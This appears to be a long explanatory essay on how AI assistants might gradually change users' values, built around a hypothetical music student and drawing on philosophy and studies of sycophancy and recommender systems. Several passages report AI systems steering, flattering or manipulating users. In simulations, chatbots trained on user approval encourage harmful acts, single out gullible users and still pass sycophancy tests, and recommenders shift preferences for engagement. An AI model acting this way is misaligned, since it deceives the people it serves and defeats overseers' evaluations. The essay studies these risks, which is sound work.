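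At twenty-one the student could still audition, though each year without practice makes success less likely. But under the thinner standard, not every lost option can count as a harm. Becoming a cellist would have ruled out most careers in finance, and nobody would mind that. Losing the ability to reconsider would be more serious. If he can no longer see why anyone would take a badly paid job they loved, he lacks something he would need to change course, and that is a setback even if he never wants to.

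The usual objection to objective standards is paternalism, which means interfering with people against their will for their own good. Many liberal philosophers accept an "endorsement constraint", under which a value is valid for a person only if that person does or reasonably could endorse it. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, gives more practical reasons for caution. Outsiders often misjudge what people stand to lose. She cites women who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine whose appeal depends on their visible purity, so closing the shrine would hurt them. Interventions can also reinforce the belief that a group's members are poor judges of their own interests. And reformers who ignore objections lose information they need to design a better reform.

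Khader mainly objects to the idea that autonomy *consists* partly in good social conditions. On that view, people in bad conditions automatically lack autonomy, which makes it easier to justify overruling them. A similar danger arises with AI. If two years with a slanted assistant made the student's values inauthentic, his parents would have an excuse to disregard his choice of career, and the developer would have one to steer him back towards music.

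Some users would resent that second remedy. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, and lists this among the most disliked traits. Respondents wanted to make their own decisions, and they suspected bias, though they disagreed about its direction. But a finding of harm can justify correcting the assistant without allowing anyone to overrule the student.

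### Why the earlier self cannot be the judge

A change can be good for someone even if the prospect of it would have dismayed him. A boy who grows up despising foreigners, and loses the prejudice after sharing a room with one, would have been dismayed to learn that this would happen. The same is true of many of the best changes in people's lives. So the fact that the student would have been dismayed at nineteen doesn't show that the change was a harm.

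L. A. Paul gives a deeper reason in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and, in an imagined case, becoming a vampire. People without children can't know what having one will be like for them, and the preferences they would use to decide may change once the child is born. It is then unclear whether to judge their choice by the old preferences or the new ones. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience partly to discover who they will become. The student made no choice of that kind, but her argument is still a reason not to treat him at nineteen as an authority on a working life he had never tried.

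Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a more gradual way of acquiring values. Someone who takes a class to learn to love music can't yet fully see why music is worth loving. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which she partly understands now and will fully understand only if she becomes the person she is trying to be. A teacher can encourage her but can't do the work for her. If we judged the change by the values she began with, we would have to count her success as a loss.

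The student did not aspire to care more about pay. This is a real difference between him and the woman in the music class, but it is weak evidence of harm because people also acquire good values without aiming at them. A man who nurses a dying parent may become more patient without trying to.

### The Anchoring Problem

An AI adviser that remembers its users needs a way to handle changes in who they are, because its advice will depend on which version of the user it is meant to help. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. Lang focuses on personalised advisers, which help people live by their own values rather than by a built-in creed such as utilitarianism. Such an adviser could "chase the horizon" by adjusting to the values and ideals the user currently holds, or "drop anchor" by keeping to the values the user began with.

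Lang imagines an adviser with two models of its user, one of the person as he is and one of the person he wants to be. Both are open to revision, and the adviser gives whatever advice seems most likely to narrow the gap between them. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has offered him. The adviser reminds him of his vegetarian ideal, and he replies that he has none. The adviser's models may have been wrong, he may have changed his mind, or he may still hold the ideal and be disowning it because it has become inconvenient. The adviser will indulge every lapse if it always defers to him, but it will miss real changes in his ideals if it never does.

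Lang's answer draws partly on Callard. Some desires compete only for time, like wanting to go to a hike and a concert on the same afternoon, but others belong to incompatible outlooks. A person with two such outlooks usually has a dominant one, which they would defend on reflection, and a subordinate one that sometimes guides their actions anyway. Lang would have the adviser support the dominant outlook by default but leave it open to challenge, because the subordinate one may be developing into a better set of values. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and an adviser following Huck's considered opinions would have told him to turn Jim in.

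Lang calls the rest of his answer *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user talk through an apparent change and each owes the other reasons. The adviser brings its record of what the user has said and done, and the user brings his feelings and his experience of life outside the conversation. The adviser presumes that a value persists unless something has changed. If the user disowns one, the adviser might ask whether he ever held it, what he felt when he heard the unwelcome advice, and whether he has met demands like this before. He has to defend only the claim that he now holds the new value, not the value itself. A sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser leaves its models as they are. It never has a veto over what the user does.

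*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical inquiry in the Socratic tradition. It describes such inquiry as apparently the only general method so far for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers how developers could respond when the moral judgments people give a system shift over time. They could reweight the judgments if the shift is legitimate, or use methods that tolerate noise if it is random, but they first need to know why the judgments shifted.

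Co-reasoning seems a sensible design for the vegetarian. It would help the music student less, because Lang's heavier burden of proof applies to abrupt changes and the student's values changed too gradually to trigger it. To detect the change, the adviser would need to compare him with a record from two years earlier. Lang's presumption of consistency allows this comparison, but it wouldn't reveal the change if the adviser had revised the record a little every month.

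The adviser may also influence the user, a difficulty Lang calls the interference problem. Users may defer to a system that seems to know them well, accept a false description of themselves, and then grow into it. He suggests letting users choose how much influence the adviser has, with a cautious setting as the default. He also argues that advertisers, friends and family already pose the same kind of risk. This seems too relaxed here. If an adviser had itself produced the student's interest in pay, it would correctly find that pay now belonged to his dominant outlook, and would keep supporting it. Lang's proposal is also purely theoretical, so we don't know whether people would put up with an adviser that questioned them closely about everyday choices such as dinner.

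### If there is no untouched self

Much of this can seem to assume a self that existed before the influence, an assumption that relational accounts of the self reject. The philosopher Annette Baier called people "second persons", because other people formed and cared for them first. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) apply this idea to AI. They describe the self as a continuous process that takes place through relationships, language and technology, and they hold that preferences arise from this process instead of existing beforehand. On this view, the nineteen-year-old cellist's parents, his teachers and whoever first handed him a cello had already formed him, so there was no original self for the assistant to lead him away from.

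This is a good objection to anyone who wants to restore the student's true self, but it does not make all influences equal, since relationships can build up or stunt the abilities people use to run their own lives. A relationship can be one-sided, like the Deferential Wife's marriage, or closed to challenge, as when a father withdraws his affection whenever someone disagrees with him. Westlund's own account of autonomy fits this reply, as she allows that a woman could freely commit herself even to norms that subordinate her, provided that she is answerable to others for that commitment. A person can meet this condition without having a self free of outside influence. The student would meet it if he took a friend's question about why pay matters so much seriously, but not if he could only repeat that everyone knows it does.

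Schiller and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could distort the process of becoming a self. A system might keep catering to people's existing preferences, which makes people more predictable but makes it harder for them to realise they want something different. Or it might exploit their changeability to keep them engaged. They add that a mix of the two could be the most effective, given the economic incentives. These two mechanisms roughly correspond to the dangers of dropping anchor and chasing the horizon, with a commercial motive added.

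They also argue that an assistant differs from a human secretary because it has no position of its own. It exists only in relation to the user's situation, and it responds from within the user's perspective. Other people look at us from outside, sometimes to our embarrassment, and Schiller and colleagues regard this as part of how anyone becomes a self. A cello teacher who thinks the student is being lazy has formed that opinion in the course of her own life, and he has to deal with it. (For how chatbots enter the stories people tell about themselves, see "How could long use change a person's sense of self?".)

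### What is different about an AI system?

Parents can be one-sided too, and they start influencing a child long before the child can consent. If the student's mother had brought up salaries at dinner every night for two years, with the same result, few people would call it a self-actualisation harm. Perhaps more people should, since a setback to someone's life is no smaller when a parent causes it.

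A mother can nag only her own children, but a slant in a popular assistant reaches everyone who uses it. Jones and Bergen point out that language models produce persuasive text quickly and at low cost. If a slant led an extra 1% of a million young musicians to give up, ten thousand careers would change, and hardly any of those ten thousand musicians could show that the slant was why they quit.

Ownership also matters. Young people usually hear from parents, teachers and friends who disagree with one another, so some of their biases cancel out. The biases cancel less if one company's model advises the student on his modules, his summer job and his bad rehearsals, and advises his friends too. Lang expects that large numbers of personalised assistants would avoid many of the risks of a single centralised system. That is true only if the assistants are independent, and those built on the same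 model may share its slant. Jones and Bergen, however, allow that AI persuasion could add little to what advertisers and campaigners already do, partly because messages for opposing sides may cancel out.

An assistant also has nothing at stake. Jones and Bergen note that language models don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that usually discourage people from deceiving one another, so a model could keep defending a weak position under pressure that would make a person back down. This lack of consequences also matters when the advice is honest. A mother who talks her son out of music may live with his resentment for decades, and she can change her mind if she sees that he is unhappy. An assistant that gave him the same advice would lose nothing if he were miserable. Its developer has revenue and a reputation to protect, but these rarely depend on how one user's life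 turns out.

None of these features is new by itself. A national curriculum reaches millions of children, a newspaper chain has a single owner, and a book has no stake in its reader's life. But critics can read a curriculum or a newspaper, and a book doesn't change in response to its reader. An assistant can combine these features with a separate, private conversation for each person, so the student and his friends could all get the same slant without any of them noticing.

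## Why would an AI system steer people at all?

The music student's assistant put income first in 190 of its 200 comparisons. The cause of this slant affects how common such slants are likely to be and who could remove them. Somebody may have configured the assistant to favour finance. The model may have picked up the slant from the text and people it learned from, without anyone choosing it. Or its training may have rewarded outputs that change users, because changed users stay longer or give better ratings. There are public examples of deliberate steering and many measurements of models' leanings. For training that rewards changing users, there is a clear theory, a good deal of simulation and a few revealing incidents.

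### Steering on purpose

Whoever runs a chatbot can give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation and the user usually never sees. Slanting a chatbot this way takes very little skill. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) used a system prompt to make OpenAI's GPT-5 argue for or against propositions such as higher taxes on the rich. A model acting as judge identified the assigned side in all 50 test conversations with simulated users.

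Some governments require a slant by law. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, oblige services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Reporters who tried the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 found that it would not discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Political movements can impose a slant without a law. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, ran a chatbot called Arya. Its instructions, which leaked in 2024, included treating the Holocaust as exaggerated. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that dictated a response on a political topic.

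It is less settled whether advertising gives AI systems a reason to steer people. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and says they do not influence the answers. Jones and Bergen worry that companies could go further and sell control over a model's biases to the highest bidder, though this is still hypothetical.

The documented cases concern opinions and forbidden subjects, and users spotted the Grok change quickly because it was clumsy. An operator who wanted to change what people value would do better with replies like those in the student's log, which contain only true statements in a consistent order. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody does this, since the pattern is hard to recognise even with access to all 900 replies.

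### Values that nobody chose

Models lean towards some views even when nobody instructs them to. They learn first from a huge body of text, to which some people contributed far more than others, then from example answers and ratings, and increasingly from principles written by the developer. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to about 1,500 survey questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The answers of models trained on human feedback were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and better-off people. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, questions from international values surveys. The models' answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

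Those models are now old, and a model's survey answers are a poor guide to what it says when someone asks about a summer job. "Values in the Wild", a 2025 paper by Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, instead catalogued the values that appeared in 308,210 real conversations with the company's model Claude. The most common values were those of a good professional, such as helpfulness, clarity and thoroughness, while others depended on the topic.

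On the best available evidence, the values are roughly those of educated people in rich Western countries, expressed in the manner of a competent adviser. This is uncertain for current models, because the comparisons between countries and social groups are the older part of the evidence. It fits the student's log fairly well. Many sensible careers offices would also put the salary first, and an assistant could pick up that habit without anyone intending to discourage students from becoming cellists.

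A model's leanings can change people only if talking to the model changes them. Eder and colleagues told a model to argue a case, and after discussing it for three to five minutes, participants had moved about 0.2 points on a five-point scale towards the model's side. Those who had disagreed with the model moved more. An assistant giving advice on modules doesn't usually argue a case, but if models' default leanings worked in the same way, the users whose values differed most from a model's would change the most, and users in general would become more alike.

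### When changing the user pays

Neither a hidden operator nor an inherited lean is necessary if the system's objective itself rewards a change in the user. Let u_t be a user's preferences at session t, and let a_t be the system's action, meaning whatever it shows or says. The user's preferences at the next session depend on both:

u_(t+1) = f(u_t, a_t)

Each session also produces a reward, such as minutes of use, which depends on how well the action suits the user's preferences at the time. If the system maximises the sum of rewards over many sessions, an action can increase that sum by pleasing the user now or by moving u towards a state in which the user is easier to please later.

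Suppose an app can fill a session with varied material or keep to one topic. Both kinds of session last 10 minutes at first. Each single-topic session makes the user slightly more interested in the topic, so the next single-topic session lasts one minute longer.

| Session | Varied: length | Varied: total so far | Single topic: length | Single topic: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
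| 2 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 14 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 19 | 145 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 29 | 390 |

A system that maximises total minutes over 20 sessions will keep to the single topic throughout, which yields 390 minutes instead of 200. The extra 190 minutes come entirely from changing the user, since the two kinds of session were equally engaging at the start. A system that looks only one session ahead gains nothing by choosing one over the other, because both offer 10 minutes.

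The one-step system can narrow a user's focus even though it starts out indifferent. If it happens to start with the single topic, it next compares 11 minutes with 10 and stays with that topic, without having planned to. The calculation also doesn't measure whether the narrowing is good for the user, since the same numbers could describe a good teacher helping a student focus on the cello.

Researchers could not tell from session lengths alone whether the app had changed its users or only learned what they like, a difficulty that Gabriel and colleagues raise. In a 2022 paper on preference manipulation, Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin allow that the users may also have changed on their own. Ruling that out requires an estimate of how people's preferences would have developed without the system.

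### Measuring and penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tries to supply such an estimate for recommender systems, the software that selects posts, videos or products. The paper simulates users whose tastes are points on a circle, all starting in roughly the same place. Users choose more predictably in some other regions of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

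A recommender that maximised engagement over the whole run scored 7.49, against 5.71 for one that looked one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues then valued the same chosen items by the users' *initial* preferences, and the long-horizon system scored −0.08 against 1.99 for the one-step system. The long-horizon system had kept users engaged with items that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The one-step system also moved users away from those preferences, though less strongly.

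To discourage this, they added two terms to the objective. One is the value of the chosen items under the user's initial preferences. The other is their value under the user's "natural" preferences, those the user would have developed with a recommender that picked at random, a crude stand-in for having no recommender. A system that moves users far from both sets of preferences loses points. After retraining with these terms, the long-horizon recommender scored 6.21 under the initial preferences and 4.57 under the natural ones, the latter up from −1.09.

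The system's engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which left it below the unpenalised one-step version. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but a company that relies on advertising would probably disagree.

Real companies can't observe preferences directly, so the paper also tests a model that infers them from past choices. The inferred scores ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the dangerous one. For an unpenalised recommender trained on simulated users, the inferred total across the three measures was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. The study is a simulation, and Carroll and colleagues say they set it up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. It therefore shows that an ordinary engagement objective can be enough to produce steering, but not how often real platforms offer the same opportunity.

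### Which version of the user should count?

The penalty treats a person's starting point, or their undisturbed development, as safe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, examines whether any such choice works in general. It lets the user's way of evaluating outcomes change over time and compares eight objectives a designer might give the system.

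Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He would rate his first exposure to one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, the second cancels the loss and the third produces a net gain, so a system planning three or more steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the new preferences allow a higher long-run average reward than the old ones, maximising total reward favours changing the person when the system plans far enough ahead.

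Shortening the horizon removes influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but it can also encourage clickbait. Clickbait gets an immediate response and loses the user's trust later, so a one-step system will choose it where one with a longer horizon would not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Judging everything by the user's initial preferences fails in a different way. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will try to keep him one, even if he later starts to have doubts. This objective formalises Lang's "drop anchor" strategy and carries the same danger. It can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to protect. Another of the paper's characters, Derek, wants to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system optimising for his initial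 ambition will steer him into poetry and keep him there.

Judging the system by the user's final preferences is worse still, because the system can shape those preferences. By that standard, Mele's Beth, whose brainwashed self approves of the brainwashing, would count as a complete success. The most cautious of the eight objectives permits influence only if every version of the user would prefer it to having no system at all. In examples like Bob's, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

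Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive best objective when preferences can change, though they take some comfort in the fact that people help one another acceptably without one. They also think that the usual way of training chatbots resembles the final-preferences rule. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so anything in it that wins them over, including flattery or an air of authority, has already influenced them by the time they judge.

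### Training on users' approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high predicted scores. Users' thumbs-up ratings are a cheaper source of approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what might happen if a developer trained a chatbot directly on those ratings.

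Researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Some of these users approved of bad advice when it was what they wanted to hear. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them in violence, theft or drug use. In another setting, the simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made these users much more likely to go ahead.

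The result most relevant to slow influence is that when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from hints in their background, such as signs of gullibility, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training barely helped. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

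This study used an early, small model and invented users, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Later research has mostly studied sycophancy, a milder product of the same pressure. The basic worry became more credible in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In its post-mortem, the company partly blamed a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models optimised for well-being, says the episode suggests that the problem is more than a rare edge case.

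In 2023 Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research described using a reward model to select a companion chatbot's replies. They trained the model on signs of engagement from the chatbot's own users, and reported conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher.

### Why approval favours agreement

Eder and colleagues studied how people respond to an AI that argues for a position. They recruited 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and measured each person's opinion on one of five topics, including animal research and quotas for women in leadership. Each person then discussed the topic with GPT-5, which was randomly assigned a side to argue and an outgoing or reserved personality. Afterwards, people rated the model and answered the opinion questions again.

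People rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with it. The correlations were modest. For trust, they were 0.29 among people whose model argued in favour and 0.24 among those whose model argued against. Matching the model's personality to the person's did not help, and introverts rated the reserved model lower than extroverts did.

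The participants were poor judges of their own persuasion. They found the agreeing model more persuasive, but the disagreeing model changed their opinions more. Few people had started at the very end of the scale, so a lack of room to move explains little of the difference. For self-actualisation harm this suggests that a model trained for approval would mainly confirm people in what they already think. That resembles the lock-in problem more than Bob's conversion. The student's interest in pay might have begun as a passing worry about debt, which an agreeable assistant then took up every week. (For what constant agreement does to people's view of themselves, see "How could long use change a person's sense of self?".)

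Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training could enlarge a small preference of this kind. In the idealised version of the method, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's predicted reward and β is how strongly the developer optimises for reward, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and the multiplier for endorsements is twice the multiplier for corrections. Training changes the ratio of endorsements to corrections from 30:70 to 60:70, so the model endorses the belief 46% of the time. If β is doubled, the multiplier for endorsements becomes four times the multiplier for corrections, and the share rises to 63%.

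Training makes a model more sycophantic if answers that agree with false beliefs tend to receive higher rewards than answers that correct them, and less sycophantic if corrections score higher. A model that rarely endorses false beliefs gives training little to amplify. Average rewards can be misleading when optimisation is strong, because a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards may outweigh many mediocre ones. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between the two kinds of answer were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up they tested.

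Rating data varies in how strongly it favours agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The rest were ties. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right. When users made unfounded moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. The preference for agreement seems to depend a lot on who rates the answers and how the developer words the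 question.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only read text and imitated example answers, each already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of flattering personal advice, learning from example answers alone raised one model's score from 41.2% to 76.6%.

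This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' result, which applies if the reward favours agreement. But it means we can't assume that the reward does, and a developer who fixed the ratings might still have a sycophantic model. Yang and colleagues would put more of the responsibility on developers' choice of training data than on users' tastes. These three models have between three and eight billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may differ.

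Developers can also introduce the pressure while pursuing admirable goals. Many now have a language model rate answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values from the "Values in the Wild" catalogue that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and had Claude write a rubric for each. They never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. The gap is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew during training. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

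### Does anything optimise over months?

A good objection to applying the preference-shift model to chatbots is that they are usually trained differently from recommenders. A recommender can learn from months of one person's clicks, but developers usually train a chat model on ratings of single answers or short conversations, often given by paid strangers, and then release the same model to everybody. The student's preferences still change according to u_(t+1) = f(u_t, a_t), but nothing in this training adds up rewards over his two years of use, so the model could not learn from it that an interest in salaries at nineteen makes him a more satisfied user at twenty-one.

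The objection seems right about standard training, and it rules out the most calculating form of steering. Personalisation weakens the objection to a limited extent. Many assistants now keep a profile of the user or retrieve earlier conversations, so a reply can depend on months of one person's history even though the training did not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with short messages written as if from particular invented users and designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference.

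This could create a loop even if the system has no long-term objective. The student mentions pay, the assistant stores it as one of his priorities, later answers emphasise pay, and he talks about it more. The one-step system in the worked example got stuck on a single topic in a similar way. The strength of such a loop is unknown. The added effect of the profile fell to 3.87 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, and to 1.82 when that conversation was about the user instead. The experiment used synthetic users and measured one reply per test, so it did not measure whether anyone's preferences changed.

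Companies can also supply the long horizon themselves. They can retrain a model on its users' feedback and release it again, as Williams and colleagues did in simulation, or test several versions and keep the one that brings people back. If a firm compares two versions for three months and keeps the one with better retention, it has selected for effects that take three months to appear, even if every training run looked only at single replies. Such a process works on users in general and can't plan a course for one cellist. It could still favour a model that makes many people a little easier to please. (For how users rate conversations in which Claude may be distorting their judgment, see "What has been seen in real conversations?".)

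## How could long use change a person's sense of self?

At nineteen, the music student thought of himself as a cellist who might need a day job. Now, at twenty-one, he thinks of himself as someone who is sensible about money. If the assistant caused this change, it could plausibly have done so in four ways. It could have agreed with him constantly, sparing him the objections that lead people to revise their view of themselves. It could have supplied the terms he now uses to tell his own story. He could have come to see himself as more like the assistant. And he could have handed over decisions to it and got out of practice at working out what he wants.

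The evidence for these ideas is uneven. Researchers have run many experiments on agreement, but the idea that people take on a chatbot's traits rests mainly on one small experiment. The work on life stories is largely philosophical, and studies of lost practice mostly concern professional and academic skills. Most of the experiments consisted of a single conversation.

### Agreement without objections

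A man who believes he is patient may learn that he isn't when his sister laughs at the idea. A chatbot that tends to agree with him won't correct him (for why training produces this tendency, see "Why would an AI system steer people at all?"). His sister still can, so the effect on self-image should be largest for people who now ask a chatbot what they used to ask their families.

A sycophantic AI could worsen a person's low opinion of themselves by agreeing with it. *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of AI tools that help people find less bleak readings of their negative thoughts, notes that a sycophantic system would go along with those thoughts instead.

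*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, explains how an AI system can make people more confident in their beliefs without bringing them closer to the truth, even if everything it says is true. This happens when people see only evidence selected to fit what they already believe and treat it as a fair sample.

Suppose the music student thinks there is a 60% chance that he isn't good enough to play professionally. Players who are good enough have a bad night at 40% of their concerts, and players who aren't have one at 80%. Each bad night therefore doubles the odds that he isn't good enough, and each good night divides them by three. Four of his ten concerts went badly. If he considers all ten, the chance that he isn't good enough falls to about 3%. If he confides his doubts to an agreeable assistant that goes back over only the four bad nights,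 the same calculation gives 96%.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. People try to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and usually go wrong by testing only examples that fit their first guess. In the new version, 557 people worked on the puzzle with a chatbot. Those who used an ordinary GPT model found the rule about as rarely, and gained about as much confidence, as those whose model was instructed to confirm their guesses. People who saw examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often. A number puzzle has a right answer and no emotional weight, so applying these results to beliefs about oneself is an extrapolation.

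*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, comes closer to real life. It reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Compared with the non-sycophantic group, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points, when people read about hypothetical conflicts.

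A judgment about one quarrel is much narrower than a view of oneself, though many such judgments could add up to one. In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues measured self-concept more directly and found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Warning people about sycophantic AI doesn't seem to stop it from influencing them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a model instructed to treat their actions as reasonable. Participants saw either no label above the chat, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or that warning plus a description of the harm sycophancy can do. As the title says, the labels changed what people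 thought of the chatbot but not its influence.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. People first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed the decision with an ordinary model or a more sycophantic one, or had no conversation, before making their final choice.

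The ordinary model was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. But compared with having no conversation, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82.3% expected the ordinary model to push people apart. The moderating effect was weaker with the more sycophantic model, but even that model did not push people further apart than having no conversation. Participants also found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, so there may be a limit to how much agreement people want.

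Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the model's replies contained enough useful information to outweigh the slant. They also fairly point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one designed not to be, so their experiment didn't show how either affects people compared with no AI. But the two experiments also differ in the information available to the model. It can give an investor information about shares that he had overlooked, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account of what happened. Beliefs about oneself are more like the quarrel, because most of the assistant's evidence about the student's playing comes from the student.

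A rise in confidence after talking to a chatbot does not necessarily mean the chatbot was sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday questions with one of four versions of a chatbot, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions. People felt less respected by the objective version, rating it 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic. Each discussion lasted only three or four exchanges, so the study could easily have missed a slower effect.

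### Who supplies the story?

People understand themselves partly through stories about how they became who they are. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) distinguishes these stories from self-knowledge (facts about oneself) and self-understanding (how one interprets those facts). Her own story includes leaving a secure job in law to pursue philosophy. The same facts would also fit a story of recklessness or escape, and the version she settles on affects what she does next.

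Osler begins with the fitness tracker, which is much simpler than a chatbot. It counts steps because steps are easy to count, and its owner may start to judge her health by them. She can then overlook qualities that are hard to count, such as kindness or bravery, when she thinks about who she is. Osler draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that numbers give people a pleasant feeling of having understood something, which encourages them to stop asking questions.

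Software can also interpret a person's life. A phone may assemble several years of Christmas photographs into a short film with sentimental music, which suggests a loving family. Osler points out that someone who had been in an abusive relationship could lose confidence in her own memories after watching such a film, even though nobody had disputed them. Recommendations can similarly affect how a person's identity develops. If a man watches a few pottery videos and the app shows him more, a passing interest may become part of who he thinks he is. Osler calls this "narrative railroading".

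A chatbot goes further because it can help tell the story. Osler worries that people will defer to its version, or build one with it that no longer matches reality. Suppose the student writes that he froze during a solo, and the assistant replies that he sounds like someone who values security. The reply seems perceptive, and he stops wondering what else might explain why he froze. If the assistant stores the remark, it may mention that he values security when he asks about internships. A year later, he tells a cousin that he has always valued security.

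The wording also matters because, as Schiller and colleagues argue, generated text tends towards an average that rarely reflects the particular position of the person who requested it. They also wonder whether people can feel that such text is theirs. If the student asks the assistant to write his personal statement for a job application, he may get a generic account of transferable skills and a lifelong interest in markets, which he then has to repeat at six interviews.

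People sometimes notice when they are absorbing a chatbot's words. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of people who use AI to handle personal communication, only a few participants reported self-doubt. One said that AI made them sound like a good communicator and asked, "is that really me?" Another felt at times that their partner was dating the AI instead of them.

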